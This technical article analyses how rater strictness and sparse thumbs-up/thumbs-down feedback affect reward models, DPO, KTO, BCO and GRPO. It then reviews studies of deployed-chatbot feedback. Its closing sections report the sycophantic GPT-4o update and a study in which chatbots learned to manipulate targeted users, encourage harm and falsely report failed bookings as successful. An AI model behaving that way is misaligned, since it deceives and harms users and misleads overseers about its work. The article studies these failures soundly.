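A rater's strictness can only affect a language model through the training algorithm, and some algorithms let more of it through than others. To trace it, call a response's quality q and suppose, as before, that a rater approves the response when

q + noise > c

The algorithms below use the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model instead of the nearly identical bell curve, so the chance of approval becomes

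P(approve) = S(q − c), where S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the criterion in place of a second response.

### What cancels and what doesn't

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits its training data, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. When a reward model learns from comparisons, the loss for one pair is

−log S(r_chosen − r_rejected)

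where the two r's are the scores of the chosen and the rejected response. As in the difference model, whatever a rater's strictness or a demanding prompt takes off both scores cancels, so it can't influence training.

With approval labels, there is no second response to subtract. The usual loss is

−log S(r − δ) for an approved response

−log S(δ − r) for a disapproved response

where δ is a constant called the shift. Given enough labels, this loss is smallest when S(r − δ) equals the share of raters who approve, which means that r − δ = q − c. Now split the criterion into its overall average c̄, an extra amount a that raters demand on a particular prompt, and a discount k that they allow for some feature of the response, so that c = c̄ + a − k. Then

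r = q + (δ − c̄) − a + k

If δ equals c̄, it cancels the average criterion, however strict that is. But a and k remain, because they vary and δ is constant. Differences in strictness between raters also make the labels less informative, as in the earlier calculations of pooled d′, because the reward model's input doesn't identify the rater.

### Free reward models

The effect of shifting all scores for a prompt by the same amount depends on how the algorithm represents the reward. An unconstrained reward model can give any score to any response. If it scores every response to a prompt 3 points too low, it still ranks them correctly, so a chatbot that sends its highest-scoring draft will send the same draft it would have sent without the error.

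The same is true in reinforcement learning. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage of training. The best possible model then gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lowering every reward for a prompt by an amount *a* multiplies each e^(r/β) and Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

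Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue more generally that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. They trained classifiers to label each response separately as chosen or rejected and used the classifier's output as the reward. A classifier that labels both responses in a pair correctly also ranks them correctly, so its chance of misranking a pair is at most the sum of its chances of misclassifying each response. After more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, they recommend such classifiers as a flexible alternative to Bradley–Terry models. However, their labels came from comparisons, so raters' criteria for approving a response did not affect them.

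With real approval labels, a prompt-only offset is harmless only if the reward model attributes it to the prompt. Suppose users are strict about programming questions and lenient about jokes, and each prompt has one rated response. Responses to programming questions contain code, so the labels are equally consistent with strictness about these questions and with a dislike of code. A reward model that learns a dislike of code will give it lower scores even where it is useful. Comparisons avoid this problem because both responses answer the same prompt.

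### When the reward is a ratio of probabilities

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, does without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

r = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is a log-ratio, which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. It can serve as the reward if we can get rid of Z(x), which is impractical to calculate because it sums a term for every possible response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that Z(x) cancels when DPO subtracts one response's reward from the other's, because Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The DPO loss is therefore the Bradley–Terry loss with log-ratios as scores.

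Methods that learn from single labels also use the log-ratio as the reward, but they have no second response to cancel Z(x). This matters because a language model's probabilities for the responses to a prompt must add up to 1, so the model can't make them all less likely. It therefore can't lower all the rewards by a, as an unconstrained reward model can.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and β = 1. One response is better by 1 unit, so raters prefer it S(1) = 73% of the time. DPO then trains the model to write it 73% of the time, however strict the raters are. Reinforcement learning with a free reward model gives the same 73%, even if the reward model learned from approval labels. This table shows what happens if we instead train on approval labels with the log-ratio as the reward and the shift at zero:

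| Criterion | Approval rate, better response | Approval rate, worse response | Probability of the better response after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (c = −2) | 92% | 82% | 54% |
| Midway (c = 0) | 62% | 38% | 71% |
| Strict (c = 2) | 18% | 8% | 94% |

Strict raters mostly disapprove of both responses, so their labels imply low rewards for both. If these are the only two possible responses, they can't both become less likely, and the model fits the labels best by making the worse one very unlikely. Lenient raters' labels imply high rewards for both, and the model fits them best by leaving both probabilities almost unchanged. Real prompts have many possible responses, so training on strict labels can also move probability to responses that nobody has rated.

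A shift of 1.88 would restore the 73% for the strict raters, and a shift of −2.12 would restore it for the lenient ones. No single shift will work for a dataset that contains both kinds of prompt.

### Kahneman–Tversky optimization

The best-known method for training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels is Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to their prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. The KTO loss is

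λ_D × [1 − S(β(r − z₀))] for an approved response

λ_U × [1 − S(β(z₀ − r))] for a disapproved response

Here r is the log-ratio, z₀ is the reference point, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable responses. Both weights are 1 by default, so KTO doesn't normally weight losses more heavily than gains.

In theory, z₀ is the average log-ratio of the responses the model would write to the prompt. Generating them during training would be slow, so KTO matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and uses zero if the average is negative. Every example in the batch shares this reference point. Its formula doesn't use the labels, so although it resembles a criterion, it can't measure how strict the raters are.

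The weights can correct for strictness. If a share A of raters approve a response, its average loss is

λ_D × A × (1 − S) + λ_U × (1 − A) × S

where S is short for S(β(r − z₀)). This is a straight line in S, so the loss is smallest at one end or the other. KTO keeps pushing the reward up if λ_D × A is greater than λ_U × (1 − A), and keeps pushing it down if it is smaller. With equal weights, the dividing line is an approval rate of 50%.

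Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that make the approved examples count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the disapproved ones. If the two totals are equal, the dividing line is the overall approval rate. For example, the strict raters from earlier (d′ = 1, c = 1) approve 31% of good responses and 7% of bad ones, or 19% overall if half of the responses are good. Weighting every example equally would push both kinds of response down, but weights that make the totals equal put the dividing line at 19%, between the approval rates for good and bad responses.

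This doesn't work if strictness depends on the prompt. Suppose half of the prompts get these strict judgements and the other half get equally lenient ones (c = −1), with approval rates of 93% and 69%. The overall approval rate is 50%, so the weights should be equal. At the start of training, each approval pushes a response up and each disapproval pushes it down by the same amount. If we count these pushes as +1 and −1, the averages are:

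| Label | Good response | Bad response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval ratings, strict prompts | −0.38 | −0.87 | 0.48 |
| Approval ratings, lenient prompts | +0.87 | +0.38 | 0.48 |
| Approval ratings, unbiased criterion | +0.38 | −0.38 | 0.77 |
| Forced choice, any criterion | +0.52 | −0.52 | 1.04 |

KTO makes both good and bad responses less likely on prompts that raters judge strictly, and makes both more likely on prompts they judge leniently. In both cases, good responses become more likely relative to bad ones, so the model still learns which are better, but more slowly than it would from unbiased raters.

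The paper contains no experiment with strict or lenient raters, but it does test a change with a similar effect. Halving λ_D has the same effect on the average loss as discarding half of the approvals, which halves the odds of approval for every response. Raters would do much the same by raising their criterion by about 0.4 standard deviations of the noise. Halving λ_D for a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5, and its score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, from 53.5 to 47.0. Scores on two other benchmarks changed by less than two points. Doubling λ_D, which imitates more lenient raters, also lowered the first two scores, to 45.3 and 43.0. Even a modest shift in criterion shared by all raters could therefore harm performance if the weights don't correct for it.

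*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) proposes DRO, which learns a value for each prompt along with the language model instead of relying on one reference point for a whole batch. This value could absorb a prompt-specific criterion as well as Z(x). DRO did better than KTO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-generated scores, but the experiments were all small-scale and used T5 models.

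### Binary classifier optimization

Binary classifier optimization (BCO) uses the ordinary approval loss with the log-ratio, multiplied by β, as the reward. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that this loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. Let w be the reward of the chosen response and l the reward of the rejected one. The DPO loss for the pair is log(1 + e^(l − w)). If we treat the chosen response as approved and the rejected one as disapproved, the approval loss is log(1 + e^−w) + log(1 + e^l). Adding logarithms means multiplying what is inside them:

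(1 + e^−w)(1 + e^l) = 1 + e^(l − w) + e^−w + e^l

The DPO loss contains only the first two terms on the right, and the other two are always positive. The approval loss is therefore always larger than the DPO loss, and reducing the approval loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

Subtracting a shift δ from both rewards, w and l, leaves the DPO loss unchanged but turns the two extra terms into e^(δ − w) + e^(l − δ). Their sum is smallest when δ is midway between w and l. BCO therefore sets δ midway between the average rewards of all approved and all disapproved responses. If the labels separated good responses from bad ones perfectly, an unbiased rater would put the criterion at this midpoint.

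A single shift can't be midway between the two rewards in every pair. Suppose the approved response in one pair has a reward of 3 and the disapproved response has a reward of 2. The DPO loss is 0.31, and the approval loss is 2.18 without a shift and 0.95 with a shift of 2.5. If a second pair has rewards of −2 and −3, the approved responses average 0.5 across the two pairs and the disapproved ones average −0.5. BCO's shift is then zero, so the approval loss is still 2.18 for each pair.

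The shift also reflects little of a criterion that all raters share. With the strict raters from the KTO example, 82% of approved responses are good, but so are 43% of disapproved ones. The point midway between the two groups' averages is therefore 62% of the way from bad to good, instead of 50%. The shift moves by only 0.12 standard deviations when the raters' criterion moves by 1.

Balancing the labels has a much larger effect. In the strict raters' case, giving approvals and disapprovals equal total weight removes about 85% of the offset that strictness adds to a free reward model's scores. When Jung and colleagues had more disapproved than approved examples, they repeated approved ones to keep training stable.

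The proof assumes that the approved and the disapproved response answer the same prompt, which is rarely true of thumbs data. The first version of the BCO paper, from April 2024, included a correction that the published version leaves out. A classifier estimates from the prompt alone how likely a response is to be approved, and each disapproved example gets the weight

P(approved | prompt) / P(disapproved | prompt)

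This weighting gives the disapproved examples a similar mix of prompts to the approved ones and balances the labels within each kind of prompt. If raters approve 19% of responses to prompts they judge strictly and 81% of responses to prompts they judge leniently, a thumbs-down counts for 0.23 on the first kind and 4.3 on the second. This would remove about 85% of the offset between the two kinds, if the classifier can recognise them. It can't remove a discount for friendly responses, because that doesn't depend on the prompt. Like forced choice, the weights also discard information about the overall quality of a prompt's responses, since a prompt with poor responses gets the same correction as one with strict raters.

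### Thumbs made from comparisons

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matches or exceeds DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They trained four Pythia and three Llama models on public preference data. To get approval labels, they split each pair, counting the chosen response as approved and the rejected one as disapproved. GPT-4 then judged the models' responses against responses from the data.

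Matching DPO was not difficult for the smaller models. In an earlier experiment, DPO and the other methods tested on models of up to 7 billion parameters added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning, a preceding stage in which the model learns to imitate good responses. KTO's advantage was clearest when both methods skipped this stage. It then did significantly better than DPO with the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, perhaps partly because DPO models that skip fine-tuning tend to ramble. The two methods did not differ significantly with the Pythia models.

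A more serious limitation is that splitting pairs produces unusually uniform labels. Each prompt gets exactly one approval and one disapproval, as if the rater had set the criterion between the two responses every time. The mix of labels is therefore the same whether raters are strict or lenient and whether prompts are easy or difficult. The comparison shows that KTO can learn from labels on single responses, but not that it can still do so when raters' criteria vary.

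The researchers checked in two ways whether KTO was benefiting from the hidden pairs. First, they discarded up to 90% of the approved examples for Llama-7B, and KTO still outperformed DPO. Discarding approvals at random changes the odds of approval in the same way as making all raters equally stricter, and the researchers corrected for it by raising λ_D to 13.33. This check therefore covers a criterion shift that is the same for every prompt and known in size to the developer.

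In the second check, they kept only one response per prompt. They trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, and measured how often its responses beat those in the data:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 60.0% |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% |

KTO did at least as well as DPO with 72% less data, although the 3-point difference is within the margin of error. In a similar test on UltraFeedback, KTO scored 50.0 on GSM8K with one response per prompt and 53.5 with both, compared with 40.0 for DPO. These are good results for unpaired responses, but the labels came from comparisons, so "approved" meant "better than another response that wasn't in KTO's training data".

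*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* suggests that KTO succeeds partly because it ignores examples that strongly contradict the model. If an approved response has a reward (after multiplying by β) that is 4 below the reference point, BCO pushes the reward up with a strength of 0.98, but KTO does so with a strength of only 0.02. Ignoring the example helps if the approval was a mistake, perhaps by a very lenient rater. But KTO may also fail to learn from correct labels that contradict the model.

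*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* proves that when people disagree about two responses, DPO can end up favouring the one the minority prefers, whereas KTO with equal weights moves towards the majority's choice. With a 60–40 split and the common setting β = 0.1, this would happen only if the reference model was already more than 57 times as likely to produce the minority's response as the majority's. With a 51–49 split, a factor of 1.5 would be enough. The theorem is therefore most relevant to pairs on which people are almost evenly divided.

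### Thumbs made from scores

Jung and colleagues, however, found that KTO usually did worse than DPO on two datasets of paired preferences, while BCO did about as well as DPO. During training, KTO's reference point soon fell to zero, and the model stayed close to the reference model. They argue that the rule against negative reference points holds KTO back, because the average reward must fall below zero for the model to move away from the reference model.

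They also tested the methods on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which run from 0 to 4. They converted a score of 4 to a thumbs-up and any lower score to a thumbs-down. For DPO, they treated the higher-scoring response in each pair as the chosen one and dropped ties, which left 7,221 pairs. About 39% of the labels were thumbs-up. No pair could have two thumbs-ups, because two scores of 4 would be a tie, so about 23% of pairs must have had two thumbs-downs. DPO could still learn which response in those pairs was better, while the other methods could learn only that both were rated thumbs-down.

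Even so, BCO outperformed DPO with all four language models, and KTO did so with the smaller ones, possibly because the thumbs labels contained information about each response's absolute quality. DPO treats a response with a score of 2 as a success if the alternative scored 1, but BCO treats both as failures.

The results on a standard benchmark were mixed. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, after training on HelpSteer2:

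| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 31.0 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 28.3 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 30.5 |

With the Llama model, KTO gained about half as much as DPO. With the Qwen model, none of the three methods helped.

These comparisons may be unfair to KTO. Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, 5 × 10⁻⁷ in most experiments, which is a common choice for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high for KTO as for DPO, starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. A low learning rate could explain why KTO stayed close to the reference model. It would not explain why the approval loss without a shift also stayed close, because BCO moved further at the same learning rate. The shift therefore does seem to matter.

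Jung and colleagues also state that they set λ_U to 1.58 on HelpSteer2 to correct for the shortage of thumbs-up labels. This would give more weight to the thumbs-down labels, which were already in the majority, and raise KTO's dividing line from an approval rate of 50% to 61%. Setting λ_D to 1.58 would have balanced the labels and lowered the line to 39%. Unless the paper's description is a misprint, they trained KTO with the wrong correction.

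This experiment also provides little evidence about raters who differ in strictness. It used the same cut-off to turn every score into a simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so strictness varied only to the extent that annotators used the five-point scale differently. Jung and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of benchmarks with real binary labels.

AI judges often give the same response different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had 12 models score the same responses ten times each, and even the most consistent model gave its own most common score only 70–80% of the time. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels made by applying a cut-off to such scores would contain a lot of random noise, but they wouldn't reproduce the lasting differences between strict and lenient users.

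In programming, labels given to one program at a time can all follow the same criterion, because each program either passes its tests or fails them. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with DPO and KTO on the same pool of programs. DPO learned from pairs of one passing and one failing program, and KTO from separate pass and fail labels. Their pass rates differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on seven measures, so KTO can match DPO when the criterion is constant. Whether it can do so with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from many different users is still an open question.

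### Yes-or-no rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use binary labels as rewards without shifting them first. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each gets a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which serves as the prompt's own reference point, then divides by the group's standard deviation. It makes responses with a positive result more likely. But GRPO needs a label for every response in the group, and a user normally rates just one. An automatic test or a model judge can label them all.

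Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how errors in the labels affect this algorithm. If good responses get a 1 with probability H and bad ones with probability F, their average rewards differ by H − F. Subtracting the group's average doesn't change this gap. Dividing by the standard deviation turns it into

(H − F) / √(m(1 − m))

where m is the share of all responses that get a 1. In their model, bad responses gradually disappear if H − F is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero, the labels give training no direction. The researchers tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python programs. As predicted, its accuracy on new problems rose when H − F was positive and fell when it was negative.

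We can use these formulas to calculate the loss from a strict or lenient criterion. The table assumes that d′ = 1 and that half of the responses are good. The last column gives the share of groups of eight in which every response gets the same label, so the algorithm learns nothing from them.

| Criterion | H − F | Gap after dividing by the standard deviation | Groups of eight without any signal |
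|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1% |
| 1 or −1 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 2 or −2 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 74% |

Raters who can tell good responses from bad at all approve good ones more often than bad ones (H > F), however strict their criterion is. As long as they apply the same criterion to every response to a prompt, their strictness slows training but doesn't reverse it.

Rad and colleagues summarize their result as noise affecting the rate of learning but not its fate. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when H − F is 0.5 as it does with perfect labels. This is right while about half of the responses are bad, but the slowdown grows as the model improves. Doubling the number of steps eventually cuts the share of bad responses to a quarter with perfect labels, but only to half if good responses sometimes get a 0. With H = 0.75 and F = 0.25, their formulas for late training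 imply that reaching 1% bad responses takes about 4 times as many steps as with perfect labels, and reaching 0.1% takes about 14 times as many.

A criterion that depends on the response can change the outcome of training as well as its speed. In the model, all good responses share one hit rate and all bad ones share one false-alarm rate. If raters with d′ = 1 and c = 0 instead lower their criterion by 1.5 for friendly responses, they will approve 69% of good but plain responses and 84% of bad but friendly ones. When a prompt has responses that are both good and friendly, training favours them because they get the highest approval rate (98%). But when a user's business plan is hopeless, the honest response may be unwelcome however politely the chatbot phrases it. On prompts where it is, H − F is −0.15, and training makes the chatbot worse.

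### Learning from one user at a time

If a developer trains a separate model for each user, a user's general strictness becomes a constant, which a shift or a pair of weights can correct for. Few users give enough ratings for this, so in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead treated all of a user's past writing as approved and other users' texts as disapproved. They then trained a small add-on to a language model for each user, using a modified BCO loss.

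Other people's texts aren't all wrong for the user, however. If everybody writes short headlines, treating other users' headlines as disapproved teaches the model to avoid short ones. Ma and colleagues therefore assume that a share α of the other users' texts would suit this user too. If L is the average loss when we label texts as disapproved, then

L(other users' texts) = α × L(suitable texts) + (1 − α) × L(unsuitable texts)

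The user's own texts provide an estimate of L(suitable texts), so the researchers can solve the equation for the loss on unsuitable texts and train on that instead. If this loss comes out negative, they replace it with zero. In signal detection terms, the method treats a share α of the thumbs-downs as misses and subtracts their expected effect on the loss.

Other users' texts usually far outnumber the user's own. Ma and colleagues warn that BCO's shift then drifts towards the larger group's average reward, so they track each group's average separately and set the shift midway between the two. BCO's published formula already weights the two averages equally, so the drift presumably comes from programs that average over a whole mixed batch.

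They tested the method on five writing tasks, including news headlines, abstracts and reviews, and measured how closely the output matched what the user had written. It consistently outperformed the alternatives, including standard KTO and BCO. Because nobody rated anything, the experiment avoids the problem of strictness without solving it. Similarity to a user's own writing is also an imperfect sign of approval, since people often use a chatbot to get something better than they would have written themselves.

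## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from deployed chatbots

The calculations so far assume that raters label every response they see. Chatbot users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response, but far more often they click neither. The share of thumbs-up among the clicks therefore depends on what prompts people to click as well as on how good the responses are.

### Two criteria with silence between them

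Signal detection theory can describe such a user with two criteria instead of one. The user clicks thumbs-up when the evidence that a response is good is above an upper criterion, clicks thumbs-down when it is below a lower criterion, and otherwise doesn't click. The two criteria can move independently. For example, if a company adds a form for users to describe what went wrong, fewer will click thumbs-down, but just as many may click thumbs-up.

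Suppose 80% of a model's responses are good and d′ = 1. The upper criterion is 2.5 standard deviations above the midpoint between good and bad responses, and the lower criterion is 2 standard deviations below it. Users then rate 3.7% of responses. The table shows what happens if the lower criterion moves by half a standard deviation, or if the model improves.

| Situation | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up as a share of clicks |
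|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.8% | 1.8% | 50% |
| Users complain more readily | 1.8% | 5.0% | 27% |
| Users complain less readily | 1.8% | 0.6% | 77% |
| Same criteria, 90% good responses | 2.1% | 1.2% | 63% |

If users complain less readily, the share of ratings that are thumbs-up can rise from 27% to 77% even when the responses stay the same. Halving the number of bad responses raises that share by only 13 percentage points.

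A simpler formula shows how much selective clicking it takes to distort the result. If Q is the share of satisfied users and every click is sincere, then

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = Q / (1 − Q) × (click rate of satisfied users / click rate of dissatisfied users)

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system that appeared to be 34% satisfactory from its feedback but had an estimated true quality of 83%. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users would have to be 9.5 times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones. The 83% comes from an earlier description of the researchers' own correction method, so it is not an independent measurement.

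They also simulated selective clicking on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the ground truth. The raw thumbs-up share was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that estimated people's clicking habits from the clicks alone were still off by 22 to 33 points. A good system whose users rarely praise it can produce the same clicks as a worse system whose users praise more readily.

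### How often people click

Users of BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot that Meta opened to the public in August 2022, rated its responses relatively often. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), early users of its largest version gave a thumbs-up to 4.0% of turns and a thumbs-down to 3.0%. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed the data up to mid-November. By their counts, 2.7 million responses received about 107,000 clicks (3.9%), of which 48% were thumbs-up. About 31% of users gave any feedback.

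Other products have much lower rates. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a Google chatbot for software developers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. On Meta AI, users can press and hold a response to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that about 0.1% of responses got one.

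People say they click far more often. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Of the roughly 400 who said how often they gave thumbs feedback, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. This may overstate how often people rate individual responses, because one visit can include many responses and people who answer surveys may be keener to give feedback. But if some users do click this often, a small group of habitual clickers may supply much of the data.

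Users also give feedback in their messages. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations. Dissatisfied conversations outnumbered satisfied ones by 13,582 to 5,447. However, the method counts requests such as "revise it" as dissatisfaction, and some of these may be ordinary editing.

### What the clicks reveal about quality

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge samples of BlenderBot 3's responses, taking the majority of three verdicts. The thumbs-down figure is an average over the reasons users gave, weighted by how common each reason was.

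| User's reaction | Number of responses | Good, according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 90% |
| No click | 2,637,942 | 83% |
| Thumbs-down | 55,798 | 49% |

Using the thumbs-up share as a measure of quality would have put the proportion of good responses at 48%, compared with the crowdworkers' figure of 83%.

If we scale the samples up to all responses, users gave a thumbs-up to 2.0% of good responses and 1.1% of bad ones, for a d′ of 0.26. They gave a thumbs-down to 5.8% of bad responses and 1.2% of good ones, for a d′ of 0.68. A thumbs-down was much better evidence about quality than a thumbs-up. This may be partly because the crowdworkers looked for the kinds of fault that users could report after a thumbs-down, such as nonsense or going off topic, so a thumbs-up for a good joke would look like noise.

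The model with two criteria overstates how reliably clicks indicate quality. In the example above, which has similar click rates, fewer than 2% of the responses with a thumbs-up are bad and 27% of those with a thumbs-down are good. The corresponding figures from the crowdworkers were 10% and 49%. Real users differ in their criteria, and some click for reasons that have little to do with quality. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because more than 5% of the messages in each set off a safety filter.

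Agreement also depends on the crowdworkers' criteria. In the earlier *BlenderBot 3* evaluation, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of thumbs-up ratings and 79% of thumbs-down ratings, compared with 90% and 51% here. Stricter crowdworkers in the earlier study would produce this pattern, although that study also tested a smaller version of the chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

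The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

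OpenAI says thumbs data is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The BlenderBot 3 data support this only weakly, since crowdworkers found nothing wrong with about half of the responses that got a thumbs-down. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky.

Thumbs ratings don't show whether users judged flattering responses more leniently or thought them better, and the same problem applies to any feature that raters favour. A side-by-side comparison could separate the two explanations, because users who are impressed by flattery will choose a flattering response more often than an equally good plain one, while users who merely hesitate to complain to a friendly chatbot have no reason to prefer it.

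### Would forced choice have prevented it?

OpenAI's pre-launch tests include side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs ratings. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. None of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI has not published separate results for thumbs and comparisons, so we don't know whether users also preferred the new model when they saw its responses next to the old one's.

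Researchers already had evidence that comparisons can reward sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. They also tended to choose truthful ones.

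Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the effect varies greatly between datasets. They used a language model to grade how strongly responses agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, made by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, made by ordinary users; and Community Alignment, made by annotators recruited from five countries. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out pairs with equal agreement.

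| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred response agrees less | Win rate of the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The more agreeable response was often better because the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, the preferred response was the more agreeable one about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most similar to ChatGPT users who compare two responses, so side-by-side tests might well have favoured the flattering model for such claims.

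Under the difference model, a 59% win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose flattery adds this much to the evidence for every response in the earlier example. When 80% of the responses are good, the thumbs-up share rises from 50% to 80%. A model that gave only good responses, without flattery, would get 79%, so flattery would look as valuable as eliminating every bad response.

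Forced choice would lead to the same mistake. The flattering model would win 58% of comparisons against the original, while the plain model with only good responses would win 55%. If flattery instead left users' opinion of the responses unchanged but made them more willing to praise and less willing to complain, the thumbs-up share would still rise to 80%, but the flattering model would win only 50% of comparisons. Forced choice would therefore have helped only if flattery had changed users' willingness to click more than their opinion of the responses.

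Like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a comparison records what people think at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who enjoys being told that a bad business plan is brilliant may choose that response over a candid one and regret it a month later.

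Thumbs data from Claude suggest that users mark down some harmful responses, but only once they notice the harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 user-rated interactions to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. These conversations had a higher thumbs-up share than average, as did those in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users showed signs, often including expressions of regret, of having acted against their own values.

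Selection may explain some of these differences, because the data include only people who clicked a rating. Such conversations became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people used Claude differently or different people gave feedback. As models improve, fewer users may complain about basic failures, which would make other conversations a larger share of the feedback.

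The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts. The rate of potentially disempowering responses changed little. The preference model therefore didn't show the strong tendency found in the thumbs data, but it didn't counteract that tendency either. The experiment didn't directly test comparisons against thumbs ratings, because the prompts were artificial and users had not rated the responses.

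### Simulated users who reward manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to repeatedly train chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their own conversations, with other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to encourage violence and substance abuse when the simulated users wanted to hear it. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking had failed and the user couldn't see that.

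In one experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful advice, but behaved appropriately with everyone else. Even if all these users switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, the overall approval rate would rise by only 2 percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to detect the problem.

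Two remedies had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data did little to reduce harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When another model removed conversations it judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of making them.

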